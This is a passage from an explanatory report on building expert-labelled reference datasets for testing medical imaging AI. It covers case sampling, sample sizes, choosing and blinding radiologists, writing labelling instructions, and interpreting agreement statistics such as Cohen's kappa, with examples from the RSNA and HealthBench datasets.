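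Negative cases from a different source than the positive ones cause more trouble. In *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets*, Kitamura, Prevedello and Colak (2024) draw on six years of running RSNA competitions to advise that negative cases should differ from positive ones only in lacking the finding, and should come from patients with the same demographic mix and reasons for being examined. If the cancers came from a specialist hospital and the healthy scans from a check-up clinic, an AI could score well by recognising the clinic's scanner. Even a timestamp in the image file can reveal the label.

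Kitamura and colleagues also separate competitions from evaluations for clinical use. Competition organisers make the test cases resemble the training cases so that the ranking is fair, whereas the test cases in an evaluation for clinical use should resemble those seen in practice. A high place in a competition is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in a new hospital.

The RSNA benchmark is heavily enriched for abnormal findings. From the 381 examinations, Wei and colleagues kept all 123 that showed a less common finding and added the 77 with the most findings, so every examination has between one and four of the 12 findings. This makes the benchmark good for comparing models on complicated patients, but it can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a normal X-ray. It also provides little evidence about outpatients, because they make up only 28 of the 200 cases.

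**Hard cases.** Dropping the cases on which experts disagree removes the least certain labels, but it also makes the test look better than it is. If an AI is right on 95% of 800 clear cases and 60% of 200 disputed ones, its accuracy is 88% on the full set and 95% without the disputed cases. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, reviewed 318 studies that used a panel of experts as the reference standard and found that some had dropped such cases. The review strongly advises against doing so for this reason.

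This step removed 619 of the RSNA benchmark's 1,000 candidates. Not all of them were ambiguous, because the radiologists were judging the software's suggestions and may all have agreed that a suggestion was wrong. Wei and colleagues write that hard examples are better at revealing a model's limits, yet their filter removed many such examples. The team used the radiologists' comments to work out a majority list of findings for 681 examinations, so it could probably have corrected and kept about 300 more.

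**Separation from training data.** Training and test cases have to be split by patient. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model may do well by recognising the patient's pacemaker or old scars. Wei and colleagues used one examination per patient, from a previously unreleased collection. Any developer can now train on the 100 published cases, so the RSNA withholds the other 100.

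### How many positive cases

The number of positive cases determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d on either side of the estimate, the team needs roughly

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

positive cases, where Se is the sensitivity it expects. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 cases after rounding up. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points takes 385. If the true sensitivity turns out to be 80%, the 5-point interval needs 246 cases, so it is safer to plan around a pessimistic guess. The same formula, with specificity in place of sensitivity, gives the number of negative cases.

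At a prevalence of 1%, finding 139 positive cases by consecutive sampling would mean labelling about 13,900 patients. The formula assumes that each case is an independent patient, and ten nodules in one lung provide less information than ten nodules in ten people. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples or for sensitivities close to 100%, where exact methods are better. Some cases will be indeterminate, so the team should collect extra cases.

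The team must repeat the calculation for each group for which it wants a separate figure. US rules for the software covered by the FDA guidance require enough cases from important subsets, such as patients with a relevant second disease or images from a particular type of equipment, to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each. A developer that wants the 5-point interval for each of four scanner types needs 556 positive cases instead of 139.

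In the RSNA benchmark, hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) and enlarged lymph nodes each appear in fewer than ten cases. Even with ten cases, a model that found nine would have a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 60% to 98%, so scores for those findings can't distinguish an excellent model from a mediocre one.

### Choosing and preparing the experts

Three experts per case is the most common choice. In the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, published between June 2012 and October 2022, the median panel had three members and the largest had 20. The shares of all 318 studies were:

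| Experts judging each patient | Share of studies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or fewer | 25% |
| 3 or 4 | 48% |
| 5 to 9 | 11% |
| 10 or more | 2.4% |
| Not reported | 13% |

This describes only what studies usually do. Kellerhuis and colleagues say that nobody has established how the number of experts affects a panel's accuracy, and they list it as a key question for research. Their review covered only PubMed, and one person extracted most of the data. But three experts do have a practical advantage, because three is the smallest panel that always gives a majority on a yes-or-no question. Kitamura and colleagues also assign at least three labellers to each test case.

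The expertise needed depends on the difficulty of the task. Kitamura and colleagues would let trainees identify which body part a scan shows, but would want neuroradiologists to diagnose multiple sclerosis. They recruit through specialist societies and usually set no minimum years of experience. They limit each person to about ten hours of labelling and offer group authorship to anyone who labels enough cases. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* used a panel of ten that included senior radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. The radiographers labelled only bone and joint images, and radiologists labelled every chest image.

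A few very active labellers can dominate a dataset. Wei and colleagues let 17 chest radiologists, from ten institutions in four countries and with 2 to 26 years of experience, choose how many examinations to review, up to a limit of 300. Three reached the limit and supplied 900 of the 3,000 reviews, while the least active supplied 34. Without the limit, the labels might have reflected the habits of three or four people.

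Labellers should practise on cases from outside the dataset before they start labelling it. In the RSNA competitions, each candidate reads the instructions and labels a pilot batch of 10 to 20 cases, which the organisers review. Anyone who scores below a minimum retrains and tries again. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, a study of rectal cancer that has spread into nearby veins, used both typical and difficult practice cases. The radiologists finished labelling within a month of training, which left them little time to drift from the shared criteria.

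Too much training can make experts' labels less independent. The radiologists in *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* learned a scoring system for fatty deposits in the neck arteries from 30 example cases. They then scored the study's own cases in five batches, with feedback and discussion after each. This is a sensible way to study learning, but in a reference dataset, feedback on the cases themselves would pull every labeller towards the trainer's opinion, and the resulting agreement would be weak evidence that the labels were right. Once labelling starts, organisers should limit feedback to misunderstandings of the instructions, which Kitamura and colleagues found to be frequent even after practice.

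A pilot can also reveal problems with the question itself. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts judged whether published research supported health claims from Reddit. After a first round of ten claims, the researchers clarified the definitions, but agreement on the next five was still low. They then removed claims that clinical trials could not settle and showed the experts which patients, treatment and outcome each claim concerned. The batches were very small, but they suggest that clearer definitions are not enough when some of the questions have no answer.

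### What labellers may see

What labellers need to know depends on what the label records. If it records a disease, they should have everything that bears on the diagnosis, including the patient's history, laboratory results and follow-up. If it records something visible in an image, knowing the history can lead them to see what they expect.

The label in the rectal cancer study was a sign on MRI, so the first two radiologists worked without clinical, pathology or follow-up information. *Development of a deep learning model to automatically localize anatomic landmarks*, a study of ultrasound in injured patients, withheld even confirmatory test results from the doctors who judged whether each video showed free fluid in the abdomen. Its labels therefore support only claims about visible fluid.

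The hardest decision is whether to show the panel the AI's output. In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation. Some investigators showed it because a panel that lacks a useful test result may reach a worse diagnosis. But showing the result risks incorporation bias. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding it, because nobody can predict which problem will be larger. To find out how much the result affects the diagnosis, a team can have the panel record one diagnosis before seeing it and another afterward, and use only the first as the label.

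Wei and colleagues hid the original reports from their radiologists but showed them the findings that software had extracted from those reports. The labels were therefore less independent of the reports than the word "blinded" suggests. The radiologists did not simply approve the suggested findings, since in 61.9% of cases the majority did not fully agree with them. The later section on AI labelling covers whether such suggestions still influence labellers.

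To keep labellers blinded, the team should also remove text and AI markings from the images and inspect a sample by eye, because software that erases such text misses some of it. The labelling platform should hide each person's answers from the others, as the RSNA's did, and present cases in random order so that a run of similar patients doesn't influence the next answer. Doctors should not label their own patients, because they may remember the outcomes.

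### Writing the instructions

Unclear instructions are common. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models, cites an analysis of the guidelines that language-technology researchers gave to human evaluators. About 77% of these guidelines had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and unaddressed edge cases. The report recommends checking a draft for these flaws before any expert sees it, which takes far less work than discovering them from conflicting labels.

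Good labelling instructions first specify whether the labeller is judging one image, a whole examination or a patient. They then define each category by what the labeller can observe, with a threshold where one exists. For example, Wei and colleagues define a rounded spot in the lung as a nodule if it measures up to 3 centimetres and a mass if it is larger. They define the heart as enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest on a PA film, for which the X-rays pass through the patient from back to front.

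The heart definition shows why a threshold needs testing on the actual cases. Most images in the benchmark are AP views, in which the X-rays pass from front to back and the heart looks bigger. The list of views has 184 AP entries and 27 PA entries. The definition gives no rule for AP views, so one radiologist might apply the same cut-off and another might allow for the magnification.

Airspace opacity, a white patch where air should be, was defined inconsistently. The written definition was air spaces filled with fluid, pus, blood or cells, but the instructions to the software that suggested the labels also included atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed. The radiologists agreed less on airspace opacity than on any other finding. Earlier studies had also found low agreement on it, so the mismatch explains at most part of the disagreement.

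Every boundary between categories needs borderline examples, preferably with the right answer and the reason for it. The RSNA radiologists could answer "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and the team told them to choose "Agree Mostly" when the suggestions were plausible, even if a finding was subtle or open to interpretation. The radiologists used "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" inconsistently, so Wei and colleagues had to merge them. "Agree Mostly" could mean either that the list of suggestions was partly wrong or that the radiologist was unsure about a finding. Separate questions for each finding would have avoided this. The comment box was optional, and because comments were missing, the team could reconstruct majority findings for only 681 examinations.

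Labellers also need a way to say that they can't tell. AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* describes the CheXpert collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, in which software marked each of 14 findings in the radiologists' reports as positive, negative or uncertain. In only 5% of the studies reviewed by Kellerhuis and colleagues did researchers ask expert panel members how certain they were, for example on a scale of 1 to 10 or as a percentage.

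An instruction document for broken ribs might offer these answers:

| Answer | When to use it | Example | What evaluators do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The labeller sees the finding | A clear break in the seventh rib | Count it as a positive case |
| Absent | The labeller checked the whole area and found nothing | All ribs visible and intact | Count it as a negative case |
| Indeterminate | The labeller checked, but the image does not settle it | A faint line that may be a blood vessel | Report it separately and show how the results change if it counts either way |
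| Not examined | Nobody checked, or the image leaves out the area | The lower ribs lie outside the image | Exclude it for this finding, or send it for labelling |

People most often confuse "absent" with "not examined" when labels come from written reports. A radiologist who checks the position of a feeding tube may not mention the ribs at all. Suppose an AI flags rib fractures in 45 patients whose reports don't mention the ribs, and 15 of these patients do have a fracture. If the dataset labels unmentioned findings "absent", all 45 flags count as false alarms, including the 15 correct ones. Uncertain findings can also be lost. When Wei and colleagues used software to revise the lists of findings from the radiologists' comments, they had it leave out any finding the radiologist was unsure about, so their agreement analysis could not distinguish doubtful findings from absent ones.

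### Evidence that instructions matter

The best evidence on how to write labelling instructions comes from an experiment published in 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, both by a group led from the German Cancer Research Center. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole bowel surgery.

For the 2023 experiment, the group recruited 864 labellers, of whom 156 worked for four labelling companies and 708 were freelancers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person received one of three versions of the instructions. The shortest had 168 words on seven slides. The middle version had 446 words on ten slides and added counterexamples and uncommon situations. The longest had 961 words on 16 slides and added pictures. Each company, and the freelancers as a group, labelled the same 234 frames four times with each version, which gave 14,040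 labelled images. The researchers compared these with high-quality reference outlines and counted an outline as a severe error if it did not overlap the reference at all.

The longer text without pictures made no significant difference, although most of the 298 professional labellers the group surveyed had expected fuller text to help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by between 13.6% and 52.3% (median 33.9%). The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those with the shortest instructions. Most of the improvement came on difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once a labeller had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the outline, so they seem to have helped people recognise what to mark.

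This result may not carry over to medical diagnosis. The experiment used one dataset, and a layperson can recognise most surgical instruments, whereas deciding whether a shadow is cancer takes a specialist. The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the version before it, so the pictures may not account for all of the improvement. Still, pictures of borderline cases take little effort to add, and they helped most on difficult images, which are also the ones specialists disagree about.

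Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, asked whether a team should spend its money on instructions or on checking. Labelling companies usually have a senior worker review and correct each label before delivery. The study compared labels before and after that review, using 57,648 labelled images from 924 labellers and 34 reviewers. With short instructions, the review brought no substantial improvement. With fuller instructions, it left the median overlap unchanged at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained after review, and better instructions helped far more. That makes sense if reviewers work from the same document as the labellers, since a gap in it will mislead both. The study had 708 freelancers, the same number as in 2023, so it probably reuses some of the earlier data and is not a fully independent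 confirmation.

In the follow-up, about 20% of the images labelled by freelancers were spam, meaning deliberately careless work done to collect the payment. The companies delivered no spam and charged 24.5% to 81.5% of what the freelancers cost.

### Tagging the cases

The team needs to tag cases while building the dataset, because some of the information is hard to recover later. Useful tags describe the patient (age, sex, ethnic group, inpatient or outpatient), how the image was made (hospital, scanner, view), the finding (size, location, severity) and the difficulty of the case (image quality, disagreement among labellers). The team should also record the evidence behind each label, for the reasons given in the previous section.

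Different people can assign different tags. Software can copy the scanner model from the image file, and hospital records supply the patient's age. In the trauma ultrasound study, four people with undergraduate anatomy training drew boxes around structures in the video frames, and a doctor reviewed every box. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in collections of skin images, compared medical crowd workers with the majority view of three dermatologists. The crowd workers matched that view on 96% of images when they looked for off-topic pictures and near-duplicates, but on only 67% when they judged whether a label was wrong. That is too low to leave them in charge of label errors in a validation set, although the paper takes the results as support for using crowd workers even on complex tasks. They are well suited to finding near-duplicates, which is valuable because the test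 set may contain copies of training images.

Difficulty tags should come from the labellers before anyone runs the AI. If someone tags a case as "hard" after seeing that the AI got it wrong, the AI will naturally do well on the rest. Wei and colleagues took the tag from the labellers by recording whether all three radiologists agreed or only two did, which lets evaluators score a model separately on each group.

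Standard vocabularies keep tags and labels comparable between datasets. Wei and colleagues matched their 12 findings to RadLex, a dictionary of radiology terms; SNOMED CT, which covers clinical terms in general; and LOINC, which names tests and observations. From a shared code, another team can see that "nodule" means the same thing in two datasets, provided the definitions behind the code also match.

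The scanner tags in the same benchmark had no such treatment. The manufacturer Carestream accounts for 176 of the 211 entries, under four spellings that differ in capitalization and in whether "Health" follows the name. Wei and colleagues found no significant difference in manufacturers between the public and private halves (p = 0.057), but their test treated the four spellings as four companies. Anyone who breaks down a model's results by manufacturer will have the same problem unless they merge the names first.

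Breaking results down by tag also leaves few cases in each group. Dividing 139 positive cases by sex and three age bands leaves about 23 per group, and a sensitivity of 90% in a group that size has a confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. The team should decide which few breakdowns matter before it selects cases, and include extra cases from those groups. If it chooses a long list of breakdowns afterwards, some group is likely to look bad by chance.

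## Measuring how far experts agree

Once several labellers have independently labelled the same cases, and before anyone discusses them, the team can measure how often their answers match.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two labellers give the same answer. It can be high even when they rarely recognise the same disease. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 1,000 images for a rare finding. Each calls 50 images positive, but only 25 of these are the same images:

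| | B positive | B negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A negative | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 images, or 95%. Yet when one of them reports the finding, the other confirms it only half the time.

### Deriving kappa

Two people who each picked 50 images at random, without looking at them, would also agree on most of the 1,000, because both would call nearly everything negative. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

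κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_o is 0.95. By chance, both radiologists would call an image positive with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and negative with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so p_e is 0.905. Their agreement exceeded chance by 0.95 − 0.905 = 0.045, out of a possible 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

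A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. Now suppose the finding is common, so each radiologist calls 500 of the 1,000 images positive, and both call the same 475 positive. They still agree on 95% of images, but the agreement expected by chance, p_e, falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.90.

Chance agreement is not observed directly, so Cohen's formula estimates it by assuming that each labeller keeps their own rate of positive answers but assigns them to cases at random. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement statistics, points out that a different assumption about chance gives a different baseline and so a different result.

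### Rare findings

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". It is often a useful warning about a reference dataset, though some statisticians treat it as a defect in kappa. In the example with the rare finding, radiologist B would have a sensitivity of only 50% if radiologist A's labels were the reference standard.

An extreme case comes from *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of patients' medical questions in Bangla with answers written by general practitioners. Two other doctors checked each of 2,000 answers and agreed on 90.4% of them, but kappa was −0.011. Both accepted 1,804 answers. Each rejected 100, but they had only four rejections in common, and random rejection would have produced about five. Ahmed and colleagues consider kappa uninformative when the ratings are this lopsided. It does show, however, that the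 doctors gave no sign of recognising the same bad answers. The team cautiously kept only the answers that both doctors accepted. But if the rejections were justified, each doctor usually missed the flaws that the other noticed, and some flawed answers probably got past both.

Several alternatives to kappa give higher values for rare findings. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2 × p_o − 1, or 0.90 for the 1,000 images. Gwet's AC1 uses 2π(1 − π) for chance agreement, where π is the average share of cases that the labellers call positive. For these images, chance agreement is then 0.095 instead of the 0.905 used in kappa, and AC1 is 0.94. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several such measures and preferred the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to the percentage agreement when one answer dominates. In one of their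 scenarios, two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 cases, disagree on the other ten and never both say no. The B-statistic is 0.895, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05. If "no" is the answer that matters, the B-statistic and AC1 do not show that the raters never agreed on it.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the four counts in the table and reporting positive and negative agreement separately. If a is the number of cases that both labellers call positive, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them does, positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c). It is 50% for the rare finding and 95% for the common one. Negative agreement, which replaces a with the number of cases that both call negative, is 97% for the rare finding and 95% for the common one.

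They should also give a confidence interval. For the rare finding, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.47 runs from about 0.35 to 0.60. The interval is wide despite the 1,000 images because only 75 of them received a positive label from anyone.

### Verbal grades

Papers often describe kappa in words, most commonly using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale as slight agreement for 0 to 0.20, fair for 0.21 to 0.40, moderate for 0.41 to 0.60, substantial for 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above 0.80. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary. Other scales can describe the same value differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, mention trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses in which kappa for major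 depression was 0.28. The trials' own scale rated this "questionable", but the Landis and Koch scale would rate it "fair".

The more serious problem is that the grade depends on how common the finding is. The 95% agreement in the example is "moderate" for the rare finding and "almost perfect" for the common one. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog could be bred. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When the researchers kept the 53 agreements but rearranged the counts so that passes and failures were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77.

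Kappa therefore depends on the prevalence of the disease as well as on the labellers. Two labellers who each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and who make their mistakes independently, will have a kappa of 0.72 if half the cases have the disease. If 2% have it, their kappa will be 0.23, although their percentage agreement will be slightly higher. A team could triple its kappa by enriching the dataset with diseased cases, without labelling any more accurately. For the same reason, it makes little sense to set one minimum kappa for every finding, or to compare kappas between datasets without checking the prevalence in each.

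### Grades, measurements and larger panels

Cohen's kappa suits two labellers and categories with no order. Other data need other statistics. This table draws partly on the advice of Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*:

| Statistic | Data | Labellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | Categories | Two |
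| Cohen's kappa | Yes/no or unordered categories | Two, who both label every case |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, such as mild, moderate, severe | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes/no or unordered categories | Two or more, with the same number for each case |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any of the above, or measurements | Two or more; some labels may be missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Measurements, such as size in millimetres | Two or more |

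**Weighted kappa** counts large disagreements as worse than small ones. The common quadratic scheme counts a one-grade disagreement as 1 and a two-grade disagreement as 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed total to the total expected by chance. Suppose two labellers grade 90 scans as mild, moderate or severe, each puts 30 in every grade, and they agree on 66 (73%). The unweighted kappa is 0.60, and the weighted total expected by chance is 120. If the other 24 scans are all one grade apart, the observed total is 24 and the weighted kappa is 0.80. If all 24 are two grades apart, the observed total is 96 and the weighted kappa is 0.20.

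Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when experts often disagree by a small amount. In the Bangla study, two doctors who scored AI answers on the five-point scale had a weighted kappa of 0.76, but they gave identical scores to only 62.5% of answers. Their scores were within one point of each other on 93.8%.

**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to more than two labellers by measuring agreement between pairs. If two of three labellers call a scan positive, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the scan scores 1/3. The average score over all scans is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels. Fleiss' kappa does not require the same people to label every case.

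In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) used an adapted Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on 22,712 chest X-rays, each read by 2 to 36 radiologists. Kappa was 0.92 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0.90 for fluid around the lungs, but 0.44 for lung opacity, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a catch-all for changes to the lining of the lungs. An average over all findings would not show this range. Rarity alone does not explain the low values, because fractures were also rare and had a kappa of 0.70.

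**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, so it is useful when each specialist labels only part of a dataset. For the 1,000 images, alpha is 0.47, the same as kappa to two decimal places, and it is just as sensitive to prevalence. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive passages from documents, shows that alpha can fall sharply when researchers calculate it separately for types of text that nearly always get the same label. A medical team would have the same problem if it calculated alpha for healthy outpatients alone.

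**The intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose labellers measure lung nodules whose true sizes have a variance of 16 mm². Consistent differences between labellers add 1 mm² and other errors add 3 mm², so the intraclass correlation is 16 / 20 = 0.80. If the nodules were more alike, with a variance of 4 mm², and the errors stayed the same, the intraclass correlation would be only 4 / 8 = 0.50.

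The intraclass correlation also has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret the figure unless the researchers state which one they used. A "consistency" version ignores that one labeller always measures larger, and gives 16 / 19, or 0.84. A version for the average of three labellers gives 0.92, which is the right figure if the dataset will use that average as its label, but overstates how reliable any one labeller is. Ordinary correlation is unsuitable because two labellers whose measurements always differ by 2 mm correlate perfectly.

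### Repeat reading by the same labeller

An expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers. To measure this, a team can wait long enough for a labeller to forget some earlier cases, then mix them into later batches without saying which they are. The team can then compare the two sets of answers using the same statistics.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Pathologists are more consistent on easier material. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, pathologists who read the same case once through a microscope and once on a screen agreed with themselves 93.9% of the time.

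Having labellers label the same cases twice helps locate the source of a disagreement. If two labellers each repeat their own answers but differ from each other, they are probably applying different rules, and the team can clarify the instructions. If neither repeats their own answers, the cases may be too hard or the categories too vague. *A Human-in-the-Loop Reference-Label Curation Framework for Task Classification During Free-Living* describes reviewers who labelled people's movements from animations. Labels differed mostly in the brief transitions between activities such as sitting and standing, both when one reviewer repeated the labelling and when different reviewers labelled the same data. This suggests that reviewers could not place the boundaries between activities precisely.

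### High agreement does not make a label correct

Two dentists who missed the same 73 of 100 diseased roots on X-rays could still have a kappa of 1. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) could check for such shared mistakes in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* because they had a tissue diagnosis for each of 149 lumps in the parotid, a salivary gland. Six examiners judged from ultrasound images and clinical details whether each lump was malignant. In four cases all six gave the same wrong answer, so a dataset labelled by that panel would have recorded those four among its most certain cases.

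If each case has one right answer, at least one of two labellers is wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. Their average error rate was therefore at least 11%. It could have been much higher, because both specialists could also have been wrong about teeth on which they agreed.

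A team should still report agreement, because low agreement is a clear sign of unreliable labels. Only 17 of the 44 dental AI studies in Alkhattab and Bokhary's audit gave an agreement statistic for their own labels.

### Why experts disagree

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Sometimes one labeller misses a finding and would accept it once a colleague pointed it out. A second reading or a short discussion will fix many of these errors. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found them to be rare among the disagreements that two radiologists reviewed, but they may be more common with long documents. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, a study of people coding scientific texts, overlooking a cue was the most common cause of disagreement on one item whose evidence was scattered through each paper.

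Labellers may also see the same thing but need different amounts of evidence before they call it positive. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from skill, using each labeller's hit rate H (sensitivity) and false alarm rate F (1 − specificity) on cases with a known diagnosis. Skill is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the threshold is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A labeller with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Another with 93% hits and 42% false alarms has the same d′ but a c of −0.64, so the two are equally skilled, but the second needs less evidence to call a case positive. In the parotid study, d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. The two least skilled examiners also had the lowest thresholds for calling a lump malignant, though the estimates of c were imprecise.

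When the true diagnoses are unknown, disagreements that mostly run one way suggest that the raters use different thresholds. In six of the vets' seven disagreements, the same vet passed the dog and the other failed it. Kappa is a poor way to detect such a difference. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement. In the first, one rater says yes to 60 of 100 cases and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they say yes to 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26, although their thresholds are much further apart.

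A third cause is classification, when labellers notice the same thing but name it differently. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions caused more of the disagreement in their data than rarity did. For "pleural other", radiologists tended to describe the specific change, such as thickening, instead of using the umbrella term. Merging or redefining categories may solve this. Some of these disagreements are only differences in wording, and *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a study of records from patients with a blood cancer, puts them in a separate category. It also separates cases in which two experts gave different answers from cases in which one declined to answer.

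Finally, labellers may disagree because they lack information or have different information. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) compared radiologists' labels for chest X-rays with radiologists' labels for the written reports on the same X-rays. One report said that fluid in the lungs had "decreased" since an earlier examination. The radiologist reading the report labelled the fluid as present, but the one who saw only the current image labelled it as absent.

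These causes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the published labels of 240 X-rays and disagreed with each other on 47. In 40 of these, one accepted the label while the other saw no finding or could not make it out. The paper attributes this to image quality, but a missed finding or a stricter threshold would produce the same pattern. A short comment from each radiologist at the time would have helped identify the cause.

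### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. To check its scoring, physicians judged whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", chance alone would produce disagreement on about 35%, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

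Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide the variation in the judgements into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance in the judgements |
| --- | --- |
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few were consistently harsh or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's 15.8% share means that answers meet some criteria more often than others, not that criteria caused 15.8% of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

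Their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual they interpret as case-specific disagreement also includes differences between cases on which the physicians agreed. For example, if both physicians pass one answer and both fail another on the same criterion, the difference adds to the residual. With two physicians per case, the variance within cases is about half the disputed share, or 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, about a quarter of the residual comes from differences on which the physicians agreed. The rest is still the largest part of the total variance, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the answers explained much of it.

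The most useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 cases, HealthBench has tags from a separate group of physicians that record what kind of uncertainty the question involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases disputed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while true medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and on whether the AI's reply admits this, but have more room to differ when each has to guess the patient's age or symptoms. The result suggests that test cases should include more detail, but nobody has tested this by adding the missing facts and asking the physicians again. The tags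 explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written questions would probably not prevent most disputes.

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases. When they disagreed, the data cannot show whether one of them holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. The overall dispute rate of 22.5% is also consistent with two situations that a developer would respond to very differently. It would arise if 13% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, since two graders agree by chance on half of the evenly split cases.

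Using more labellers shows how widely expert opinion varies. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test set of 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists labelled independently. All five judged atelectasis absent on 200 images and present on 32, so they disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the set.

No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, either. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that inconsistency in each physician's own grading could account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on the breast biopsy study, which involved a very different task. A few hundred repeated gradings, with five or more physicians on a random sample of cases, would answer both questions at a small fraction of the cost of the original 60,896 gradings.

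## Combining several expert opinions into one label

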